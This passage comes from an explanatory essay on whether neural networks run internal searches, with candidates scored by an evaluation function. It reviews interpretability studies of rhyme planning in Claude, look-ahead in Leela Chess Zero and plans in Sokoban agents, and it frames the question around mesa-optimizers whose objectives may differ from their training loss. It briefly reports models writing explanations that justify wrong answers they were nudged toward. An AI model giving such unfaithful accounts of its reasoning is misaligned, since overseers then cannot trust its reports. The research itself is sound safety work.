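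In the network that computes a sum and a difference, swapping either activation alone also leaves the choice at A. But half the sum of the two activations is $s_A$, and half their difference is $s_B$. We can therefore convert the activations 10 and 2 into scores of 6 and 4, replace the 6 with 3, and convert back to get activations of 7 and −1. The difference is now negative, so the mouse chooses B, as predicted.

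*Distributed alignment search* automates this translation. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it, researchers keep the network's weights fixed and train an invertible map $\varphi$ from the activations $h$ to new coordinates $z = \varphi(h)$. They swap some coordinates to get $z'$ and feed $\varphi^{-1}(z')$ back into the network. Training adjusts $\varphi$ to make the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions. The share of matches on new swaps is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or swap accuracy for short.

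A perfect score would support a claim about which algorithm the network runs, but would not show whether that algorithm is a search. The animal classifier also passes a test of this kind. If we replace its score of 3 for "fox" with a 1 from another photograph, it returns "cat". An even coarser algorithm, "take the input and output the answer", has no intermediate variables to swap, so any network with the right outputs implements it. Anyone who claims that a network searches therefore has to specify which intermediate values the search uses.

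### When the map can be anything

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map $\varphi$ to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, the swap test becomes trivial. Given a network and an algorithm for the same task, some map makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts, provided that:

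1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
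5. The network solves the task.

The proof works because a single real number can encode an entire input. The map encodes the whole input in every coordinate, so any variable in the algorithm can be read from any one of them. A swap then usually creates a combination of coordinates that no single input produces. The map must convert this combination back into activations, and it can be defined to give activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. For the mouse, the map could do the comparison in place of the network, by sending "donor's A, original B" to any activations that make the network choose B.

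This closely resembles Chalmers's result about input records. A layer that keeps all the information about its input is such a record, and each new coordinate can depend arbitrarily on the whole layer, which is what he warned against. A network that met the five conditions would count as running a search, a set of stored rules, and any other procedure that has the same outputs and fits into its layers. This doesn't apply to the difference-only mouse network, which violates the second condition because both runs gave it a 2.

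The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers almost surely satisfy the second assumption before training, if we ignore rounding, but they acknowledge that the second and third can fail in some networks. The theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists, which doesn't guarantee that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples.

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train such maps. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to determine whether the pairs were alike, with equal vectors in both or in neither. With linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the activations, swap accuracy for the two intermediate equalities fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer represents them there. With a complex non-linear map, the drop disappeared. The most complex map even achieved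 over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, where guessing would get about half of the swaps right.

In another task, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Complex maps reached 100% swap accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results from the start of training.

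These random networks violate the fifth condition, so the experiments cover a case that the theorem does not. They show that a trained map can supply an ability that the network lacks. But the maps failed for a proposed algorithm that first copies the first vector, with swap accuracy staying around 50% for every kind of map. Further tests by Sutter and colleagues suggest that their non-linear map was too small, since the information seemed to be present in the activations.

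### Which maps to allow

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, which blocks the construction in the proof. Sutter and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the largest Pythia model's progress on the names task, as we would expect if the maps reflected what the model had learned. But the researchers could not justify this intuition formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model.

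Networks may also store some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models represented days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. If a network stored its candidates or their scores nonlinearly, a linear map could miss them. Failing to find a search with linear maps is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

A linear map can also find a variable that the network doesn't use the way the proposed algorithm does. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that such maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate a variable in the proposed algorithm. The sum-and-difference mouse network illustrates how this could happen. Its choice depends only on the difference, but the map also needs the unused sum to recover $s_A$ and $s_B$. We could say that the network scores both cheeses, or that it computes a difference and also stores a sum it doesn't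 use. The swap test can't decide between these descriptions, because a network that stores the two scores separately differs from this one only by a linear change of coordinates.

According to *Parasite Features*, more expressive maps increase the risk. In one of its experiments, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, because the real variable may be stored non-linearly.

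Another option is to allow non-linear maps but prefer simple ones. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, simpler maps gradually became sufficient, so the complexity of the map seems to carry information. But it is unclear how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, and researchers who use probes have argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector, so they can't magnify a faint trace of information. The paper notes, however, that more than one map can connect the same network and algorithm.

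If simpler maps are preferred, the claim that a network searches can be tested by comparing search with other algorithms. Researchers could check whether "score several moves and take the best" fits the network with a simpler map than a rival algorithm that applies stored rules. They could also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If search fits the untrained copy equally well, the map probably accounts for the fit.

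Even a good fit between a network and an algorithm might not show where the network represents the scores. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the two can agree under every corresponding intervention without this revealing where each variable is in the network. Locating the variables requires a further match between particular variables and separate parts of the network, much like the separate regions in Chalmers's account.

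Researchers can also constrain the map by requiring it to work on unfamiliar inputs, rather than by limiting its form. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, swap accuracy was low, apparently because the map had memorized facts about particular names. Geiger and colleagues also think that questions about implementation are best addressed by looking at generalization and prediction.

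A success proves more when the inputs are less familiar. In Sutter and colleagues' other experiments, complex maps generalized to new examples of the same kind, even on random networks, and the researchers could not fully explain why. For the mouse, fitting the map on some pairs of cheeses and testing it on similar pairs would be too easy a test. A harder test would use sizes and distances outside the original range, or add a third cheese and check whether raising its score makes the mouse choose it.

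This restriction best fits the purpose of the 2019 definition, which was to help predict what a network will do in new situations. If a map works only on mazes like those used to fit it, we can't use the search it identifies to predict which way the mouse will go in a different kind of maze.

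## What counts as a candidate inside a network's activations

Before researchers can test whether a network scores several options, they have to decide which of its activations are the options. Suppose that the mouse choosing between two cheeses has a network that stores each one's size and distance as a pair of activations, (9, 3) for A and (5, 1) for B, before subtracting to get the scores of 6 and 4. The pairs are clear candidates, for five reasons:

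1. Each pair stands for an option, which is going to that cheese.
2. Each pair has a rival in the same forward pass.
3. An experimenter can change one pair and leave the other alone.
4. A later step takes each pair and computes a score from it.
5. Either pair can lose. If A's distance rises from 3 to 6, its score falls to 3 and the mouse goes to B.

Under the generate-and-evaluate definition, a candidate needs at least one rival, or there is nothing to select from. It also needs a score, or the selection doesn't depend on an objective. Candidates must be able to change separately, because otherwise the network may hold only one description that fits both. Each must also be possible to reject, because if an option can never be rejected, the network has probably already decided on it.

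A representation can carry information that the network uses without standing for an option. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper on Anthropic's Claude models, describes an experiment with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The researchers could read "spider" from the model's activations, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When they replaced this representation with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. So the model uses its representation of a spider as a fact about the question, not as an option in a choice between spiders and ants.

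### Uncertainty and single plans

Two kinds of network are easy to mistake for one with candidates. One only spreads probability over several outputs, like the animal classifier, which gives "fox" the highest probability but also gives some to "cat" and "dog". The other computes a single plan, such as "right, right, up", and follows it.

| Condition | Uncertain classifier | Network with one plan |
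|---|---|---|
| Stands for an option | If a label counts as an option | Yes |
| Has a rival | Yes | No |
| Can change separately | Yes, for separate logits | Nothing to separate it from |
| Receives a score | No, the logits are the scores | Possibly |
| Can lose | Yes | Only to a default |

The classifier does not meet the definition because a logit is already a score, and none of the classifier's activations stands for "fox" before the last layer produces that label's logit. In the mouse's network, (9, 3) stands for cheese A before the subtraction turns it into a score of 6.

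Some uncertain networks don't represent separate candidates at all. Suppose a language model has stored only that a line of verse should end in the sound "-abit". A probe could then predict both "rabbit" and "habit" better than chance, and it would look as if the model represented both words. But an experimenter could not remove one word and keep the other, because both predictions depend on the same stored sound.

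With the single plan, changing "up" to "down" changes the mouse's route. This shows that the network uses the plan, but not that it chose the plan over another. A different version of the network might check the planned route for cats and keep the mouse where it is if it finds one. That network scores its plan and can reject it, but only in favor of a default that it need not represent or evaluate. Judging by the mouse's behavior alone, this looks like a choice between two plans.

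The last condition distinguishes candidates from decisions. Late in any forward pass, some activations correspond to the move the network is about to make. These activations represent an option and control the output, but they may result from an earlier selection or from no selection at all.

### Candidates in an unfamiliar form

A learned search might not use candidates that look like solutions. NicholasKees and janus point to chess masters, who remember positions better than novices because they group the pieces into familiar structures. This advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random, so their way of remembering evidently leaves out most possible arrangements.

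A network could save space in the same way, and this could hide information from a linear probe. Suppose three pawns can each stand on any of eight squares. That gives 512 possible arrangements, so specifying one takes 9 bits. If only eight arrangements ever occur in real games, the network can number them from 0 to 7 and store the number in 3 bits. Suppose one pawn is on f3 in arrangements 1, 2, 4 and 7, whose binary codes are 001, 010, 100 and 111, and on f4 in the others. The pawn is on f3 whenever the number of ones is odd, and no linear probe can read that from the three bits. The network stores the pawn's exact position, but a researcher using a linear probe would conclude that it doesn't.

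Compression can also discard detail. In chess, a piece is pinned when it can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. The concept is the same anywhere on the board, so a candidate like "exploit the pin" could cover several moves without specifying any of them.

NicholasKees and janus also suggest that a network might search over constraints. A long trip will probably require booking a flight and getting to an airport, whatever the destination, so it makes sense to settle these first. A serious threat in chess is a similar constraint, because every good plan has to deal with it. A network could represent two threats, rate how serious each one is, and ignore the lesser one. Each threat would have a rival and a score, could change separately, and could be rejected. The only difference from a typical candidate would be that a threat doesn't stand for an option.

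A network that doesn't represent options individually may still search. The definition of a candidate could instead include anything that represents a set of options, such as all the moves that stop a given threat. But almost any feature of a position makes some moves better and others worse, so almost any feature could then count as a candidate. Identifying search would depend mostly on evidence that the network scores candidates and that some of them lose.

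A probe can miss candidates that are not in the format it was built for, and a positive result is also ambiguous. Researchers have trained probes to read "king safety" from the chess network AlphaZero, but NicholasKees and janus point out that such a probe might be reading something correlated with it, like the number of pieces on the board. Interventions don't completely solve the problem, because it is hard to see how to make a network treat the king as safe without altering much else it represents. An intervention might therefore be unable to change two real candidates separately just because they share parts.

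### Planned rhymes

The best-known evidence of candidates in a language model comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They built a more readable substitute for its MLP layers, with 30 million features that often correspond to recognizable concepts, and diagrammed how these features influenced each other. Because the substitute is imperfect, they treated the diagrams as hypotheses and tested them by suppressing or strengthening features in the real model.

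Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found important features at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for words that would complete the rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit". They had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and for the meaning combining at the last word. In NicholasKees and janus's terms, the rhyme was a constraint that produced two solutions.

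Several interventions at the line break tested whether these features matter:

- Suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line as well as the end. The model replaced "like" with a transition that suits "habit".
- Suppressing both words and adding "green", a feature from another poem, made the model more likely to end the line with "green". The same intervention at any other position had no effect.
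- In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. It usually built a sensible line around the word.

For the carrot couplet, this is good evidence that "rabbit" and "habit" stand for options, are present together and can change separately. An option can also be rejected, since the model chose "rabbit" over "habit" in the ordinary run and switched to "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". A model that had stored only the sound "-abit" would not behave this way.

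The missing condition is the score. The rhyme features activate both words, and "rabbit" may just be more active. In that case its activity is the score, and nothing evaluates the word itself. The line break would then resemble the classifier's last layer, except that the model uses the result to write a whole line. Some of the injections also make evaluation seem doubtful. After a line ending in "light", the model with "green" injected wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. A later step that checked the planned word against the rhyme should have rejected "green", though an artificially strong injection might overwhelm a check that normally works.

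It is also unclear how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their substitute model lacks features for some words. They say their diagrams give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes.

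*What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models on measures of planning and describes circuits that parallel the ones in Haiku. It also cites Turpin and colleagues, who nudged models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote explanations justifying them. The paper argues that a model must already represent the suggested answer before it writes the explanation. This is plausible, but it is evidence of a single future output, and the right answer need not have been present as a rival.

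### Several words in one readout

The researchers who replaced "spider" with "ant" used a method that can show many concepts at once, which makes it useful for finding rivals. Their *Jacobian lens* turns the residual stream $h$ at layer $\ell$ into a ranked list of words:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\big)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ gives the average effect, over a thousand prompts, of a small change in $h$ on the final residual stream at the same position and later ones. The function norm rescales the result, and the matrix $W_U$ converts the final stream into logits. $h$ tends to make the model output the words near the top of the list, either immediately or later. The researchers can also exchange two words by swapping how strongly $h$ points in each word's direction and leaving the rest of $h$ unchanged.

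The rhyme experiment was repeated on Claude Sonnet 4.5. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When "fight" was replaced with "light" in the activations, the line ended with "morning light". So a planned word affects the words before it in this model too, but the experiment didn't involve a second planned word already competing with the first.

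Other readouts do contain several related words, but most of them are not rival options. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 represents 21, 42 and 49. All three rise through the rankings together, then reach the top in the order of the calculation. They don't compete, because the model needs 21 to get 42. In another test, the model had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". Only one can be right, but they look like uncertainty about a quantity rather than rival options, since the model can't choose how long the line is.

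The researchers also asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, they ranked ten items by their strength in the lens and by their probability in the output. The two rankings were typically highly correlated, more so in later layers. The items could be a set of scored candidates, but the uncertain classifier would produce the same result. When the researchers replaced "soccer" with "rugby", the model named rugby. In the systematic version of this test, they chose replacements that had not been among the model's ten likeliest answers, so the swaps introduced new items rather than changing the relative strengths of existing ones.

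The clearest case of a choice between two strategies did not show two competing candidates. The prompt included a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and whether the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model had to repeat its last choice or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but only the appropriate one was strongly present in the lens. Swapping the lens contents between the happy and sad cases reversed the model's choice, so "repeat" represents an option and controls the output. The model may have compared the strategies somewhere else, or it may have used a simple rule that links "happy" to "repeat".

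The lens can't rule out the hidden comparison. It identifies only concepts that match a single token, and its readouts are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. At most about 25 words are meaningfully active at a time, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When it continued a passage and had to break its lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. The model could compare options in the same unseen part of the activations.

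### One line of play in Leela

Competing candidates are easier to look for in chess, because researchers know the legal moves and can calculate which is best. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Leela normally combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search, but the paper studies the network alone, which chooses a move in one forward pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own residual stream.

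The researchers wanted positions that rules of thumb would not be enough to solve. They started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move and kept the roughly 22,500 that the full Leela network solved but a weaker version could not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's move separately, so the rook move is the third.

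If the network looks ahead, the square where the third move lands should matter before that move is possible. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as adding a pawn, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations of one square at a time from the altered position into the original and measured the drop in the correct move's log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take 50% to about 37%.

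One of the network's attention heads often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Zeroing that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's 4,095 other connections together. Other heads link squares a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. In puzzles with longer solutions, stopping the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. The network therefore seems to compute what the piece would do after landing there.

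A probe also read the third move's landing square from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The experiments are strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. The heads that follow up the third move are a hint of scoring, since a player has to know a move's consequences to judge it.

There is no evidence of a rival line, however. Jenner and colleagues say that they studied a single line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several, which is what they would call search. They also kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so their results cannot show it rejecting a good line. They found no comparable effect for the opponent's reply, which a minimax search would have to consider. They suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles. It often captures a sacrificed piece, and the first two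 moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones.

### Two lines at once

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines and alternative lines. The fifth move's landing square mattered in most types of puzzle. The seventh move's landing square had a small effect, and a probe could read it only slightly better from Leela than from a random network, so the seventh move seems to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The same attention head was important for the third, fifth and seventh moves, depending on the pattern of squares. Probes could read the opponent's moves accurately, although patching the squares of those moves had no strong direct effect.

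For the test of alternatives, Cruz needed puzzles in which Leela gave substantial probability to two lines. Each line's first move needed a probability of at least 30%, and once it was played, the next two moves had to be at least 70% likely. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and the solution could not be a checkmate. About 600 of more than 4 million puzzles qualified.

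With the two lines labelled A and B, patching the square where B's first move lands made A's first move more likely, and vice versa. A network that was merely uncertain would do the same. Patching the square of B's *third* move also often made A's first move more likely, which is more informative because an uncertain classifier has no future moves to disturb. The important attention head also seemed to carry information along each line separately, with little exchange between the two.

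This is the best evidence that Leela has rival options that can change separately, but it doesn't show that Leela compares them. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1. Suppose A has 50%, B has 40% and everything else has 10%. If patching lowers only B's logit by 1, A rises to 67%. So each line could affect only the logit of its own first move, and the softmax at the output would produce the apparent competition. That would still fit the generate-and-evaluate definition if Leela scored each line internally, but the trade-off between A and B isn't evidence that it does.

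The samples are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group for which Cruz shows results. In some handcrafted positions with two possible checkmates, the head did connect squares from different lines, so the separation isn't universal. Cruz says the experiments can't show whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

### A good line that loses

If Leela's lines are candidates, it should sometimes represent a line and then reject it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many such cases in the same network using the *logit lens*, which applies a network's output stage to activations from an earlier layer to see what the network would have answered if the remaining layers had added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", some intermediate layer gave the correct solution but the final output was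 wrong.

The look-ahead still worked in these positions. A probe could decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one example, removing the single connection that Jenner and colleagues had identified lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network thus represented the winning line, and this still supported the line's first move, but the network gave another move a higher probability.

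The winning lines usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases Leela played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela's late layers generally favor safe moves. To test this, they altered the activations at layer 13 so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's choice of move. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, it solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

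Leela, a chess network, can represent a line of moves but play a quiet move instead. The quiet move may come from a general preference for quiet moves, without Leela representing the moves that would follow or evaluating where they lead. To establish that the quiet move is a rival candidate, researchers would have to check whether Leela also represents the future moves that follow it and whether those representations also affect the choice.

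The logit lens shows different moves leading at different depths in Leela, but this doesn't settle whether those moves are candidates. In one puzzle, captures led in the early layers, checks by layer 9, a quiet rook move at layer 12 and finally the correct knight sacrifice. NicholasKees and janus had suggested that transformers find candidate solutions early and refine them over the remaining layers. In Leela, the ranking of moves has almost nothing in common with the final ranking until the last few layers, so this looks more like replacement than refinement. The sequence doesn't establish that the network searches by trying one move after another, because each reading shows only which moves the output stage would favour if it were applied to unfinished activations. For the captures to be candidates, later layers would have to process them as candidates, score them and reject them.

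Together, the three Leela studies offer some evidence for every condition except scoring, but each used a different kind of puzzle. Jenner and colleagues used puzzles that Leela solves, Cruz used puzzles in which it does not clearly favor one of two moves, and Sandmann and colleagues used puzzles that it gets wrong. A candidate has to meet all the conditions in the same forward pass, and nobody has shown this for any single set of puzzles.

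It is also unclear what a score inside Leela would measure. The network has a second output, which estimates who will win from a given position. Sandmann and colleagues gave it the position after the correct move and the position after the move Leela chose, and in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the correct move higher. Leela can therefore favor the better move's resulting position when given it as input, but still choose a different move in the forward pass that selects one.

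## What counts as an objective that scores the candidates

People use the word "objective" for at least five things connected with a network, and Leela's estimate of who will win is only one of them. The mouse choosing between two cheeses could have all five:

- The *training loss* is the number that training reduces, such as the average time the mouse takes to reach food. (In reinforcement learning, training raises a reward instead.) A program outside the network computes it, and after training nothing has to compute it any more.
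- The *output logits* are the network's final numbers for "go to A" and "go to B".
- A *represented goal* is information about what the network steers towards, such as an activation that marks the cheese's square.
- A *prediction of success* estimates how well things are going, such as a 0.8 chance that the mouse will eat today.
- An *evaluation function* takes each cheese's size and distance and returns a score, 6 for A and 4 for B, and the mouse goes to the cheese with the higher score.

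Only an evaluation function counts as an objective under the generate-and-evaluate definition. The main concern in the 2019 paper was that a network's own standard could differ from its training loss, so the loss can't serve as evidence of that standard. A represented goal may only steer behavior, as a thermostat's target temperature does, without being used to score candidates. A prediction of success is a single number for the present situation, so a prediction of 0.8 doesn't rank one cheese above the other. It becomes an evaluation function if the network predicts 0.8 for going to cheese A and 0.6 for going to cheese B, and chooses A because its prediction is higher.

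Logits come closest, since they do rank alternatives. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats them as measures of how much a language model values each option. Picking tokens at random with softmax probabilities is mathematically the same as adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total:

$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T\,\varepsilon_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of option $i$, $\varepsilon_i$ is noise from an extreme-value distribution, and the *temperature* $T$ sets how much the noise matters. With logits of 2 and 1, the model picks the first option 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. Economists use the same formula to model people's choices, but they have to estimate $\ell_i$ from those choices, whereas a researcher can read it directly from a neural network.

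The formula fits any network that ends in a softmax, including the animal classifier, so a fit is not evidence that anything inside the network evaluated the options. A fit doesn't guarantee stable preferences either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* treats it as an open question whether a model's choices are consistent enough to count as preferences.

### Three tests for an evaluation function

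An evaluation function should apply to more than one candidate, and its ranking of them should predict which one the network selects. Changing the function should also change the choice in the expected direction on many different inputs.

The last test is the most demanding. Suppose an experimenter finds the weight that the mouse's network gives to distance and triples that weight. Each pair below gives a cheese's size and distance.

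| Cheese A | Cheese B | Size − distance | Choice | Size − 3 × distance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 3) | (5, 1) | 6 and 4 | A | 0 and 2 | B |
| (8, 2) | (6, 1) | 6 and 5 | A | 2 and 3 | B |
| (9, 1) | (5, 2) | 8 and 3 | A | 6 and −1 | A |

If the weight belongs to an evaluation function, the mouse should switch to B in the first two cases and stay with A in the third. If the intervention just pushed the mouse towards B, it would go there all three times. Testing only the first pair could not distinguish these two possibilities.

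A network may also respond to an intervention on something it hardly uses. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three properties of a representation: whether the information is there (availability), whether the model uses it spontaneously when choosing (recruitment), and whether changing it can change the decision (susceptibility). Suppose the mouse's network also adds 0.01 times each cheese's smell to that cheese's score. Smell normally ranges from 0 to 5, so it adds at most 0.05 and almost never matters. But if an experimenter sets B's smell to 1,000, B's score rises by about 10 and the mouse goes to B. The experimenter would have to use values in the normal range to show that smell matters in ordinary choices.

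### Does "explicitly represented" mean readable?

Hubinger and colleagues require the objective to be "explicitly represented" in the system. The critic who discussed the key-collecting network argued that people fail this requirement, although they are supposed to be the model case of a mesa-optimizer, since evolution selected them for reproduction and they pursue their own goals. Someone who lists options and their costs in a spreadsheet and picks the cheapest meets the definition. But people mostly walk around, look for food, talk and do their jobs without doing anything like this. Even when they compare a few alternatives, he saw little reason to believe that the brain scores them with an explicit objective function.

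A commenter objected that people who plan a terrorist attack surely search through strategies for ones that serve their goal. The critic conceded that such organized deliberation might count, but said he meant typical behavior. The commenter also suggested that the brain's objective could be encoded in the strengths of its neural connections. He argued that comparing options continually trains a person's heuristics, so the comparison is the most important part even if heuristics mostly determine any one decision. The critic was willing to call this an objective function, but not an explicit one. By "explicit" he meant that one could easily extract the content, and he predicted that extracting a coherent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult.

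If "explicit" means easy to extract, the definition excludes people and perhaps most large networks. Safety researchers could read and check the objective of any network that did meet it. But whether a system counts as an optimizer would then depend on how good the researchers' tools are, so a network could become one by definition when someone built a better probe, even if nothing inside the network had changed.

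If it is enough for the weights to encode an objective, people qualify, but so does almost everything else. The weights of the first mouse network, the one in the corridor, encode "approach the cheese", and every network's weights encode whatever it tends to do. Such an objective is close to the sham objective. It also gives researchers no reason to expect the goal to be in a particular place in the network.

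The chess program Stockfish, whose search uses a learned network to score positions, suggests an intermediate view. Programmers know exactly where this scoring function is, can run it on any position and can replace it with another. But its standard for a good position is spread over many weights, and nobody could easily write it out. The generate-and-evaluate definition only requires an evaluation function whose scores are used to select among candidates, so a learned function like Stockfish's should count. Researchers who had located one could at least use it to check which of two positions scores higher, even if they could not state its standard in general.

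As the critic worried, safety researchers who expect a clean objective may still spend their effort trying to extract one that doesn't exist. Another commenter on the 2019 definition thought that how explicitly networks represent objectives would depend on how people build AI. He expected networks to represent objectives roughly as people do if progress comes mainly from larger networks and more computation, and more explicitly if it comes from designs that specify a role for each part. TreeQN is a small example of such a design, because its designers gave it separate functions for rewards and values.

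### An evaluation function without an overall goal

Finding an evaluation function may not reveal a system's goal, because the function's scores are often estimates of something else. For example, a chess program might look a few moves ahead and score positions by counting pieces, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and 1 for a pawn. Its programmer wants it to win, but someone who found only the evaluation function would conclude that its goal is to collect pieces.

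Each description is useful for different predictions. "It plays to win" is right if checkmate is within reach of the search and the program gives it an enormous score. But if the only way to win is to sacrifice a queen for an attack that takes ten more moves, the program will keep the queen, as "it collects pieces" predicts. Similarly, an A* heuristic's estimate of 3 for point B helps the program reach the goal, but the number alone doesn't identify the goal.

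NicholasKees and janus point out that a search may also work on smaller or simplified subproblems without ever referring to the full target. For example, someone planning a trip might compare flights by price, and that score would not reveal the purpose of the trip. They also argue that a system that breaks its problem into parts has an incentive to use one general search procedure and give it a different target for each part. Researchers who found where the target enters the procedure would then see the target change from one moment to the next.

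A later critique extends this point. It says the 2019 paper treats an internal search as if its objective governed the network's whole output, whereas a language model could run a harmless search as one of many intermediate steps. For example, the model might score several words by how well they rhyme. A network could contain hundreds of such searches, each with a clear evaluation function, but have no objective that covers them all.

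### Reading and changing plans in Sokoban

The most detailed evidence about an evaluation function in a trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network design called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) for such tasks. They trained it with model-free reinforcement learning and gave it no built-in planner.

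The version that later researchers studied has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 *channels*, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. The network keeps these numbers from one move to the next, so it can continue working on a plan while it plays.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network that plays a box-pushing game. They require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. One set of probes predicted, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. A second set predicted whether the player would step onto the square again, and from which side. Probes that read only the network's activations for a single square did far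 better than probes that read the same square of the board itself, so the network had computed something about its own future moves.

When these predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow over successive runs through the layers, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some puzzles, the probes first show a direct route, then a longer one when the direct route turns out to be blocked. The network also makes use of extra time. When Bush and colleagues made the player wait for five moves at the start of 1,000 puzzles, the decoded plans became better predictions of what it later did.

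To test whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues made 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Normally the network takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of the first set of puzzles and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6% of the second set. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. The box interventions worked less often in the first layer, succeeding in 56.2% of puzzles.

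These experiments are strong evidence that the network has plans and acts on them, but they don't test how it scores plans. Writing "never" along a route removes the route as an option, rather than lowering its score and leaving the network to select among the routes. Bush and colleagues' evidence that the network evaluates plans consists of individual examples, such as the blocked routes, and they describe it as qualitative.

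### How one path wins

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the mechanism in another DRC network. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and classified 59 as *path channels*. In a path channel for "box right", a high number on a square means the player will push a box right from there. Erasing what the path channels had kept from the previous move reduced the share of puzzles the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. When they edited the channels for box and player movements to indicate a different move, the player made such a move in 88.1% of cases.

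Taufeeque and colleagues could also trace how the network builds a path. It uses *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square:

1. Some kernels detect boxes, targets and the player, and start short pieces of path next to them.
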